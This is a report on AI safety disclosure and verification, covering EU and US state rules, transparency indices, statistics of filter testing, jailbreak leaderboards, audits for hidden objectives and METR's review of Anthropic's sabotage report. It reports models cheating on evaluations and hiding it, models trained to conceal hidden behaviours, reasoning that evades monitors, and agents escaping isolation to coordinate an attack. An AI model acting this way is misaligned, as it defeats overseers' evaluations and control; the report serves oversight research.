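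Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI). Signing is voluntary, but providers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, and the Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed. The Code's Safety and Security chapter commits these signatories to write a Model Report before placing a model on the market.

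The Model Report is the closest thing in current law to a safety case. The developer must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The report must include all relevant evaluation results, with the scoring method, the effort put into eliciting the model's abilities, and human scores where they apply, as well as every safety measure and its limitations. The developer must attach any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, or explain why it used no outside evaluators.

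For each relevant evaluation, the developer supplies at least five random samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs. Random selection stops a company from showing only its best examples, and a reader can learn a lot about a test from five samples, such as whether the "dangerous" questions were really dangerous. But five samples are far too few to check a failure rate. If a filter misses 1% of requests, five random samples have about a 5% chance of including a miss. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it would need hundreds to check a claim like the filter's miss rate.

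The Code handles different versions of a model better than the state laws do. The report must describe the versions on the market or in use and how their safeguards differ, and the Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. A contractor version without a biology filter would belong in the report if the developer knew about it.

Developers give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company that the Office thinks is acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version with the reasons for going ahead. The company must update the report when something, such as further training or a serious incident, materially undermines its justification. For its most capable models, it also sends a new version at least every six months, with some exceptions, and includes a log of changes.

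| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Framework; transparency report with risk summaries | The same, with a framework "in detail" | The same, with machine-readable summaries; redacted audit report | Summary of training content; sometimes a summary of the Model Report |
| What goes only to officials | Summaries of risk from internal use | The same | The same | Full Model Report; technical documentation on request |
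| What it covers about third parties | How far they took part in risk assessments | The same | The same, plus the auditor's findings | Their reports, or the reason for having none |
| When the main duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

### What developers may leave out

The three state texts have the same redaction rule. A developer may make redactions needed to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it in the published version, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

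This is better than a silent omission, because readers learn that something is missing and an investigator can later compare the two versions. But the developer describes the redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", a large exception that lets a company shorten the explanation too if it considers it sensitive. For example, a developer that removes the list of deployments that run without the biology filter could plausibly cite cybersecurity, and a reader might see only a note that the company had withheld "deployment details for security reasons".

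In Illinois, the auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, although the developer can insist that the auditor read them on company premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, and even the state's emergency agency and attorney general get a redacted copy.

In the EU, the AI Office receives the full Model Report, except where national security law requires cuts. The public may receive nothing, because signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard, and the Code does not require them to mark or explain the removals. The public in California can therefore expect to read more about a model's risks than the Code guarantees to the public in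 the EU, although the AI Office receives far more than California's regulator.

### How much companies disclose

The third Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, is the most detailed measurement of what developers disclose. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the inputs to a model, the model itself and its use. They invited the companies to submit their own reports and gathered the information themselves for six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

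The drop exaggerates how much companies have retreated, because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies that had never taken part. But part of the drop is real, because some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Scores also depend heavily on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

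A total score also combines safety with other topics, such as water use and the pay of data workers. Only a minority of the 100 indicators concern safeguards. Five cover whether the company lists the safeguards it has added to the model, matches them to risks, reports how well they work, lets outsiders reproduce that result, and describes its protection against theft of the model. Three more cover safeguards in the company's own products, for outside developers and for business customers. Another useful indicator is whether the company discloses the quantization of the model it serves. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money, can change a model's behaviour, so disclosing it helps show whether users get the model that was tested.

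There is little sign in the index that the companies with the most powerful models disclose the most. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 36, while the three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. Publishing weights also didn't guarantee openness about other things. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose flagship models anyone can download, averaged 30.

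The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses the safety practices of nine companies more broadly. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, gathered public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026 and sorted them under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded each company in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

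The reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can reconstruct a score. The differences between domains are more informative than the totals. Grades for information sharing ranged from B+ to D-, and that B+ was the highest grade in any domain. The best grade for safety frameworks was a B-. Companies are evidently better at sharing information than at making firm safety commitments. Five of them published new or fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but the reviewers found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The institute urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment that executives wanted.

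*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about eight commitments made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Apple and IBM, scored zero on the commitment to secure model weights.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, so Apple may guard its weights extremely well without discussing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some commitments suit some companies badly. A promise to protect weights, for example, means less for a company that gives its main models away. They criticize the White House more strongly, because it collected the promises without creating any way to monitor them or to tell the public what companies had done, so two years later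 much of the implementation remained uncertain. IBM scored zero for weight security but 95 in the transparency index, which suggests that scores depend heavily on what a scorer asks for.

### Late, missing and disputed documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release and a fuller one later that month. In an open letter in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute,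 had examined the model.

The delay was roughly as long as the EU's Code now allows, but under the Code the regulator would from the start have had the company's reasons for going ahead. California has no grace period, so a developer must publish before it deploys or at the same time. A release that a company calls experimental is not exempt unless the company could show that it was giving people access mainly to evaluate the model.

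In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would not be one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This was reasonable if the model had no dangerous capabilities that earlier models lacked, but only OpenAI had the test results needed to check that. The company published some safety results for the model the following month. State law now gives developers less discretion over which models count as frontier models because it defines them by training compute, though outsiders usually can't check that figure either.

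In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own safety framework. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability under the framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It said its tests and internal experts indicated that this model could not. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law.

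OpenAI may well be right about what it meant, but it interpreted an unclear rule in its own favour after building the model, and relied on its own tests to show that the rule did not apply. If the framework had named the test and the score that would trigger the safeguards, the Midas Project could have looked up the result.

### How much of a checkable claim gets published

The laws cover the seven entries of a checkable claim unevenly.

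| Entry | State transparency reports and frameworks | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Summary of risk assessments and results | Justification for accepting the risks |
| Version and configuration | The model and its release date | Versions on the market or in use, and how their safeguards differ |
| Evidence | Summary | All relevant results and methods, with random samples |
| Threshold | Capability thresholds, in general terms | Criteria for acceptable risk, with safety margins |
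| Known failures | Not required | Limitations of every safety measure |
| Who can check, with what access | How far third parties took part | Outside reports, and the access evaluators had |
| What voids it | General rules for when a changed model needs a new report | Foreseeable conditions that would undermine the justification |

A developer could satisfy the state laws while properly filling in only about two of the seven entries, the claim and part of the evidence. The Model Report can cover all seven entries, but it is organised around whole risks, such as biological weapons, so a developer might justify its decision on biological risk without giving a separate threshold for the filter. The only outsiders sure to read the report are at the AI Office.

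Today's better public documents fall in between, at about three or four. A good system card or risk report states a conclusion, names the model, gives a fair amount of evidence and discloses some weaknesses. It seldom gives a numerical threshold set in advance, and even more rarely gives the conditions that would void a particular claim. Wan and colleagues found that companies often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat their evaluations.

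A reader checking the filter claim can often learn that the filter exists and sometimes how it performed in the developer's own tests. No state law specifically requires the developer to publish what share of traffic the filter examined, whether the tested version is the one in use, or which deployments run without it.

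## What can testing the model show, and what can it not show?

Outsiders with an ordinary account can check some claims about a model without its developer's help. The simplest check is to rerun the developer's test, if the developer has published the questions and scoring rules. A very different result means that the developer made a mistake or that the model has since changed. A matching result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer already had the questions. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test can change the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

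A private test set reduces this problem. The tester writes new requests of the same kind and keeps them from the developer. If the model refuses 94% of the public requests but only 70% of the private ones, the published figure is a poor guide to how the model handles new requests. Testers have to keep writing new private requests, because each one they use passes through the developer's servers, where staff could save it.

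A test set estimates how often a model fails, while a red team keeps changing its approach until it finds a failure. If one red team finds nothing, another still might. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. They found no serious misalignment, but several OpenAI models cooperated more readily with misuse, including requests about biological weapons, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Anthropic thought it especially useful to compare notes with other developers, because designing test scenarios involves more choices than one team can explore.

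Testers also have to read what the model did, not just its score. Britain's AI Security Institute found that models searched the internet for solutions to its tasks and probed the evaluation software for answers. CyberScoop reports that the models did not acknowledge the cheating. A model that scores well by finding the answer key hasn't shown the ability the test was supposed to measure. NIST therefore wants evaluators to think about loopholes in their own tasks, as developers already do when they train models.

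### Testing with the safeguards on and off

An ordinary user sees only the combined effect of all the safeguards. To find out what each one contributes, a tester needs the developer to switch some off.

Suppose a tester sends the same 1,000 dangerous requests to a model in three settings. With no refusal training and no filter, the model answers 950. With refusal training alone, it answers 40. With both, it answers 2. The developer could truthfully report that only 0.2% of dangerous requests got an answer. But the training prevented most of the answers, and the filter missed 2 of the 40 requests that got past the training, or 5%. That miss rate is a problem if the developer describes the filter as its main safeguard, or if someone finds a way around the training.

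OpenAI gave external testers this kind of access to GPT-5. They could use the model with its normal filters, with the filters off, and in a version with neither filters nor training to refuse harmful requests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They received both early versions and the final candidates for launch.

Those settings let a tester measure the filter on requests that get past the model's refusals, which arguably matter most. To measure the filter on every kind of dangerous request, the tester would want a fourth setting in which a model without refusals runs behind the working filter. Any dangerous request that the model answered would then be one the filter missed, because nothing else could have stopped it.

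### How many clean tests are enough?

If the filter misses a share *p* of dangerous requests, and each request is an independent random draw, the chance that it catches all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the filter catches all *n* requests, the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*.

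Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%. A claim of under 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 such trials. Each failure during the test raises the number of trials required.

| Claim about the miss rate | Trials needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 300 | about 475 | about 630 |
| Under 0.1% | 3,000 | about 4,750 | about 6,300 |
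| Under 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 475,000 | about 630,000 |

A tester can plausibly write 300 good questions about biological weapons by hand, but not 300,000. Software can produce that many by rewording a smaller set, but then the trials are not independent. If the 300,000 questions are variations on 300 originals, and the filter treats all variations of an original alike, the tester has in effect run 300 trials and can still claim only "under 1%".

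The bound also assumes that the tester reports every run. Suppose a developer tests 20 filters on 300 new requests each, and every filter has a true miss rate of 1%. The chance that at least one filter catches everything in its test is nearly two in three, and the developer may honestly believe that this filter is better. Testing it on another 300 requests that played no part in choosing it would usually expose the mistake.

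Testing can disprove the coverage part of the filter claim but can't prove it. If a dangerous request gets an answer in one of the company's apps but the filter blocks it in another, coverage is probably incomplete. But testers can use only the routes open to them, and the public had no access to the contractor platforms where Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months. Finding such a deployment requires evidence from inside the company. Testing alone also can't prove that the tested model is the one in use.

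### Why attackers do better than the test set

The 3/*n* bound assumes that requests are independent and randomly sampled. Real attackers violate both assumptions because they learn from each refusal and look for the filter's weakest points.

If a filter misses 1% of requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has slightly under a 10% chance of getting at least one through. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), which summarises findings from the International AI Safety Report, puts the success rate of attackers who get ten attempts at about 50%. That figure shows how quickly a few more attempts can help, but it doesn't carry over directly to a biology filter because it is for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model processes.

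FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It was looking for "universal" jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical or biological weapons. The experts found many times more universal jailbreaks than the random search did in two of the models, with half as many attempts. Neither approach found any in the other two.

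A filter's average miss rate is almost meaningless for someone who has a universal jailbreak. The filter might miss 0.3% of an ordinary test set and still miss most requests that use a particular jailbreak, if the test set contains few or no examples of it. The 0.3% would be a correct measurement for typical requests, but the developer's claim matters mainly because of atypical ones.

For this reason, a red team's result should include the effort it took. FAR.AI reports what it cost to find a working universal jailbreak, which was over a hundred times more for the strongest model than for the weakest. The cost depends on the attackers' skill, though, and FAR.AI used only publicly documented techniques, so it describes its standard as a minimum. The 3/*n* bound does apply to its random search, where a thousand trials without a successful attack mean that under 0.3% of attacks assembled that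 way would work. The bound doesn't apply to the 500 expert attacks, because they weren't a random sample.

### Comparing developers

A shared set of tests lets people compare companies that would otherwise each report results from their own tests. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. One measures how often a model working as an agent cheats to get a good score. Another measures how often an attacker using prompt injection succeeds within 15 attempts. The figures below come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

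| Test | Among the lowest rates | Among the highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating, across 25 scenarios | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8%; Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 4.1% | Google Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8%; xAI Grok 4.7, 50.9% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Google Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.5% | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3%; Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64.7% |

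The large gaps between models are much more informative than the small ones. Grok 4.7 cheated in half of all runs, so it must have cheated in at least 13 of the 25 scenarios, and one odd scenario can't explain its score. But a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could be due to a single scenario. Running each scenario hundreds of times would not help, because the uncertainty is about which other situations would lead the model to cheat.

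A second benchmark supports this reading. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, from October, found cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 78% for Grok and 75% for Gemini, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less than the Grok and Gemini models tested on both benchmarks, but its own rate differed between them by a factor of almost three. A developer that claimed "our model cheats in under 5% of tasks" would be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other, so a developer making such a claim has to name the test.

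A good result on one test also does not predict a good result on another. Google's models had the worst cheating rate in the table and the best resistance to prompt injection, although these were different Gemini models. iAfrica reports, without giving a figure, that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. This is the most relevant finding for the filter claim, and a test of single requests would miss it.

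Gray Swan also works for the companies it ranks. Gray Swan (2026) advertises that 11 recent system cards cite its work, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, and an OpenAI model came first for cheating. The company says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, so the partnership evidently didn't secure it a good rank. Outsiders could rerun the scenarios to settle whether these ties affected the rankings.

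### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow claims, such as that a model has a certain ability or withstands a specified kind of attack. They object to using the same tests to show that something a tester can't observe, such as a hidden objective, is absent from the model. They call such a claim fragile, meaning that it may be true but is poorly supported.

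They also argue that governments have built this weakness into their rules. For each rule, they estimate the level of access that its accepted evidence assumes and the highest level that outside evaluators such as METR routinely get. The difference is the "audit gap". The levels start with querying the model, then move up through reading documents, grey-box access and white-box access to checks by state bodies with legal powers of access. They colour a rule green if verifiers already have the access it assumes, amber if special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that verifiers do not have at any scale.

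Their inventory has 21 entries, including laws, voluntary standards, a vetoed bill and the developers' own frontier AI frameworks. Sixteen are amber. Three are red: a group of articles in the EU AI Act on high-risk systems, California's SB 53, and SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme is part green and part amber, because behavioural tests can support most of the claims it covers. They left one entry, a United Nations resolution, without a colour. When they recoded the five most debatable amber entries, the main result stayed the same, and no rule was green for all of its claims.

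The coding is rougher than this suggests. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text. The colours also don't follow strictly from the definition. SB 53 and the EU's Article 55, which covers the most advanced general-purpose models, have the same access code (behavioural testing plus documents), but one is red and the other amber. The colour seems to depend on how ambitious a claim the coders think the rule makes. They assume SB 53 requires a developer to establish the absence of hidden objectives, but the law requires a summary of the developer's risk assessments and their results. Seth and Sankarapu concede that a company can comply with SB 53 while the gap remains, and that lawmakers may have deliberately settled for evidence of a sound process. The inventory is therefore poor evidence that 20 or so rules demand the impossible, but better evidence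 of a danger that readers will take compliance as proof that somebody has verified the model's safety.

### Does a hidden property leave a trace?

The argument depends entirely on the premise that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had it. If the two records are identical, it is nearly a tautology that no analysis of them can tell the models apart.

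Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if they do, finite behavioural testing can't single out one explanation of good behaviour from others that would produce the same results. The paper notes that tests are still informative, since they can reveal violations and put an upper limit on how badly the model behaves under the tested conditions. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) finds a similar limit and suggests two remedies: testing for finer distinctions and adding a source of evidence that the tested system doesn't control. Server logs would be one such source.

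*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that two models can give the same answer to every possible input but have different weights, such that a harmless update makes one of them misbehave. Querying the models before the update can't reveal which one will. An auditor who has tested version 4.1 of a model therefore can't assume the result holds for version 4.2, even if the developer changed something unrelated.

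These proofs show that perfect concealment is possible, but not how often real models achieve it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) now provides some evidence on this. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or having a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if any guess was right, and ran 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool set.

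The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only a chat interface, and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool, in which a second AI model writes many varied prompts and the agent reads all the replies. The models rarely confessed, but some of them displayed the behaviour in ordinary answers. So for these models, the premise is false more often than not when the investigator has a good tool.

The result gives less support to claims that a model has no hidden behaviour. Every model in the benchmark had one, and the agent worked from the premise that there was something to find, so the experiment can't show how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. When they had instilled the behaviour using documents that described it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. When they had used example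 conversations, followed by the stronger of two methods for training the model not to disclose the behaviour, most of the tool's advantage disappeared. Nobody knows which of these cases a hidden aim that arose by accident would resemble. The models were also based on Llama 3.3 70B, which is far less capable than today's leading models.

Still, when a method that catches some hidden behaviours finds nothing, that is some evidence that there are none. Suppose an auditor initially puts the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour at 10%, and uses a method that detects 58% of such behaviours and never flags a clean model. A clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%, or to about 6.7% if the method detects only 35.5%. Seth and Sankarapu are right that a clean result is far from proof, but wrong if they mean that such tests provide no evidence about hidden properties. In the riskiest case,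 where a capable model conceals something well, the detection rate might be so low that a clean result hardly changes the chance.

The premise also matters little for the filter. A filter is usually a separate classifier that sorts requests, and an auditor can measure what it blocks without knowing whether it has aims of its own.

### What access to the model's internals adds

Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. They suggested that interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally, might overcome this limit. In their example, a tester wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. A tester with black-box access can only try examples and look for flattery, but one with access to the internals can check whether a classifier can recover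 the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If it can't, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is much better evidence that the model doesn't flatter users in this way than a list of examples in which it didn't.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested such methods in a blind game in which separate teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. By Seth and Sankarapu's account, teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team without access to the data. The successful teams had unusually broad access, including the weights, the model's internal activity and specially prepared data. This is good evidence that a team with deep access can find a hidden objective that a team with less access misses. It is weaker evidence that the interpretability tools themselves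 helped, because the losing team also lacked data, and reading a model's training data may be an easier way to learn what the model was trained to do.

Researchers have also had success with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to detect one thing, such as deception. In one 2025 experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even that 1% would make the probes hard to use on real traffic. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe run on 100,000 responses would flag nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones and about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. Auditors could still use the flags to decide which responses to check first.

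*AuditBench* is the most direct comparison of internal and external methods so far, and the internal ones did worse. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent several white-box tools, including one that describes the model's internal activity in plain language and others that push that activity in a chosen direction. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained with example conversations. A tool meant to make the model more honest lowered the overall rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

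The investigator agent was part of the problem. Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers assessed them alone, but the agent used them too little, failed to tell useful evidence from noise, or didn't reach the right guess from what it saw. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and skilled people or a stronger model might do better. Even so, an auditor with limited time should probably start with a large and varied set of prompts, and add white-box tools for particular questions. The best black-box tools also required more access than an ordinary chat window gives, so an auditor would still have to negotiate for it.

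### The limits of interpretability

An auditor can have all of a model's weights and still not understand them. One obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are a popular method for separating these concepts, but Seth and Sankarapu list results in which the method did worse than simple probes or no better than random baselines. *AuditBench* likewise found that it gave little benefit on any type of model.

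Verification also has a theoretical limit. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the networks grow. The problem is even harder for some simplified versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. These are worst-case results, and the paper acknowledges that restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify. These results rule out a general procedure for certifying any model, but a check on one property of one model could still be useful.

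Probes can mislead too. A probe may detect a pattern that accompanies deception but doesn't help cause it, and that pattern may disappear in new situations. A developer that knows which probe an auditor will use could train the model to pass it, just as it could train the model on a public test set.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot that tries to allow for this by requiring three kinds of evidence to agree. If the claim is that a model reliably refuses detailed requests for help with making biological weapons, a probe should be able to identify from the model's internal activity which requests call for a refusal. Altering the parts of the model that seem responsible should make refusals drop. Comparing the model before and after safety training should show that the mechanism appeared during that training. An independent body sets minimum scores beforehand, the verifier repeats each analysis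 on a fixed computing budget, and the result is published whether or not the claim holds up. Seth and Sankarapu think the probes and some of the smaller experiments are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The full set is not yet practical on the largest models.

This would clearly improve on a bare refusal rate, since it would help show whether the refusals come from a stable mechanism or from familiarity with the test. But it doesn't answer Seth and Sankarapu's original question. The pilot accepts only claims that a model reliably does something in a stated context, which a verifier can score on new examples. "The model has no hidden objectives" is not such a claim. Seth and Sankarapu say that if the pilot fails to make such evidence reproducible, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. There is already a good case for narrowing claims about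 hidden objectives.

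## What does an audit of the whole company add?

An auditor can test one model thoroughly, report the results accurately and still mislead readers about the company as a whole. Developers run many models, in different configurations and behind different safeguards, and the danger may come from a model the audit didn't cover. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole from an examination of one part, and they describe four ways it can happen.

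### How a correct finding can mislead

The auditor may look only at the most visible or best-behaved system. By October 2026, Anthropic had finished training three models more capable than any it had released, and its staff were using them for research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Someone who examined only the public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had not sped up, apart from one jump in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this argument fails once the internal models are included (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

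A model can also stay the same while the software around it changes, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. Suppose a filter gives every request a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 50, and an auditor measures a miss rate of 0.4%. A month later, students complain that the filter blocks their biology homework, so an engineer raises the cut-off to 70. The model's weights and version number haven't changed, but the audited miss rate no longer applies to the filter in use.

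Another error is to examine the parts of a system but not how they interact. A user can split a dangerous question into several harmless-looking ones and ask each in a separate chat, and a filter that checks one request at a time will let them all through. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows a similar problem on a much larger scale. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and coordinated an attack that lasted several days. Testing one agent alone could not have shown what hundreds would do together.

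Finally, a company may protect its public product well and its internal systems badly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its filter. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers. METR reports that in 2026 one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal security systems and the software that monitors its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An outsider testing the public product would have had little chance of finding them.

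To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to consider three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. The hardware matters because every training run and deployment uses chips. If an auditor knows how many chips a company has and what they were doing, unexplained use may indicate an undisclosed model. Knowing how the company makes decisions helps the auditor judge its documents, since a risk assessment deserves less trust if its author's bonus depended on an early release.

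### An audit, step by step

METR's review of Anthropic's pilot risk report followed most of the steps of an audit, though on a small scale. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) had concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR worked on the review from August to October 2025 and described the process in an appendix to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

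An audit starts with the company and the auditor agreeing on its *scope*, meaning the risks and systems the auditor will examine. Preferably, they also agree on what would count as a pass before either has seen any results. Anthropic's report covered nine routes to sabotage, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It did not cover the risk of a model helping novices make biological weapons, so METR had no reason to ask about the biology filters, which were not running on the contractors' traffic at that time.

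The parties then agree on the auditor's *access*. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision about Opus 4's autonomy. METR could also talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model. A deeper audit would include model internals and records of how the company used its chips. Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors already do.

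The *document review* produced the most useful result. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions that its conclusion would depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that training had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it produces before answering. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out, and monitors that read the reasoning will miss them. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could have been an honest mistake, and a reader of the public report could not have known to ask about the pressure.

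*Interviews* let an auditor check written answers against what staff believe. METR asked to speak to employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers and so couldn't repeat them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it had interviewed only one person when it published, which is very little evidence about a company. A larger audit would include people from safety, security, policy and product teams, because the engineers who are meant to follow a policy may see it quite differently from the safety team that wrote it.

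The auditor should also *reproduce some of the company's tests*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends starting with results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Rerunning them can expose coding errors, biased scoring or results that depend on the exact wording of the prompt. The pilot review was weak in this area. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 compared with earlier models. It considered testing Anthropic's monitors on METR's own examples of bad model behaviour, but decided that these differed too much from what the monitors were meant to detect.

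Before a review is published, the company can make factual corrections. An early draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant, largely because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in its own report. These fixes are good for safety, but they make the company's first attempt look better than it was. Brundage and colleagues suggest recording the company's objections and the auditor's replies. METR improved its practice in March 2026 by publishing separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's next sabotage report and recommending the review of the original.

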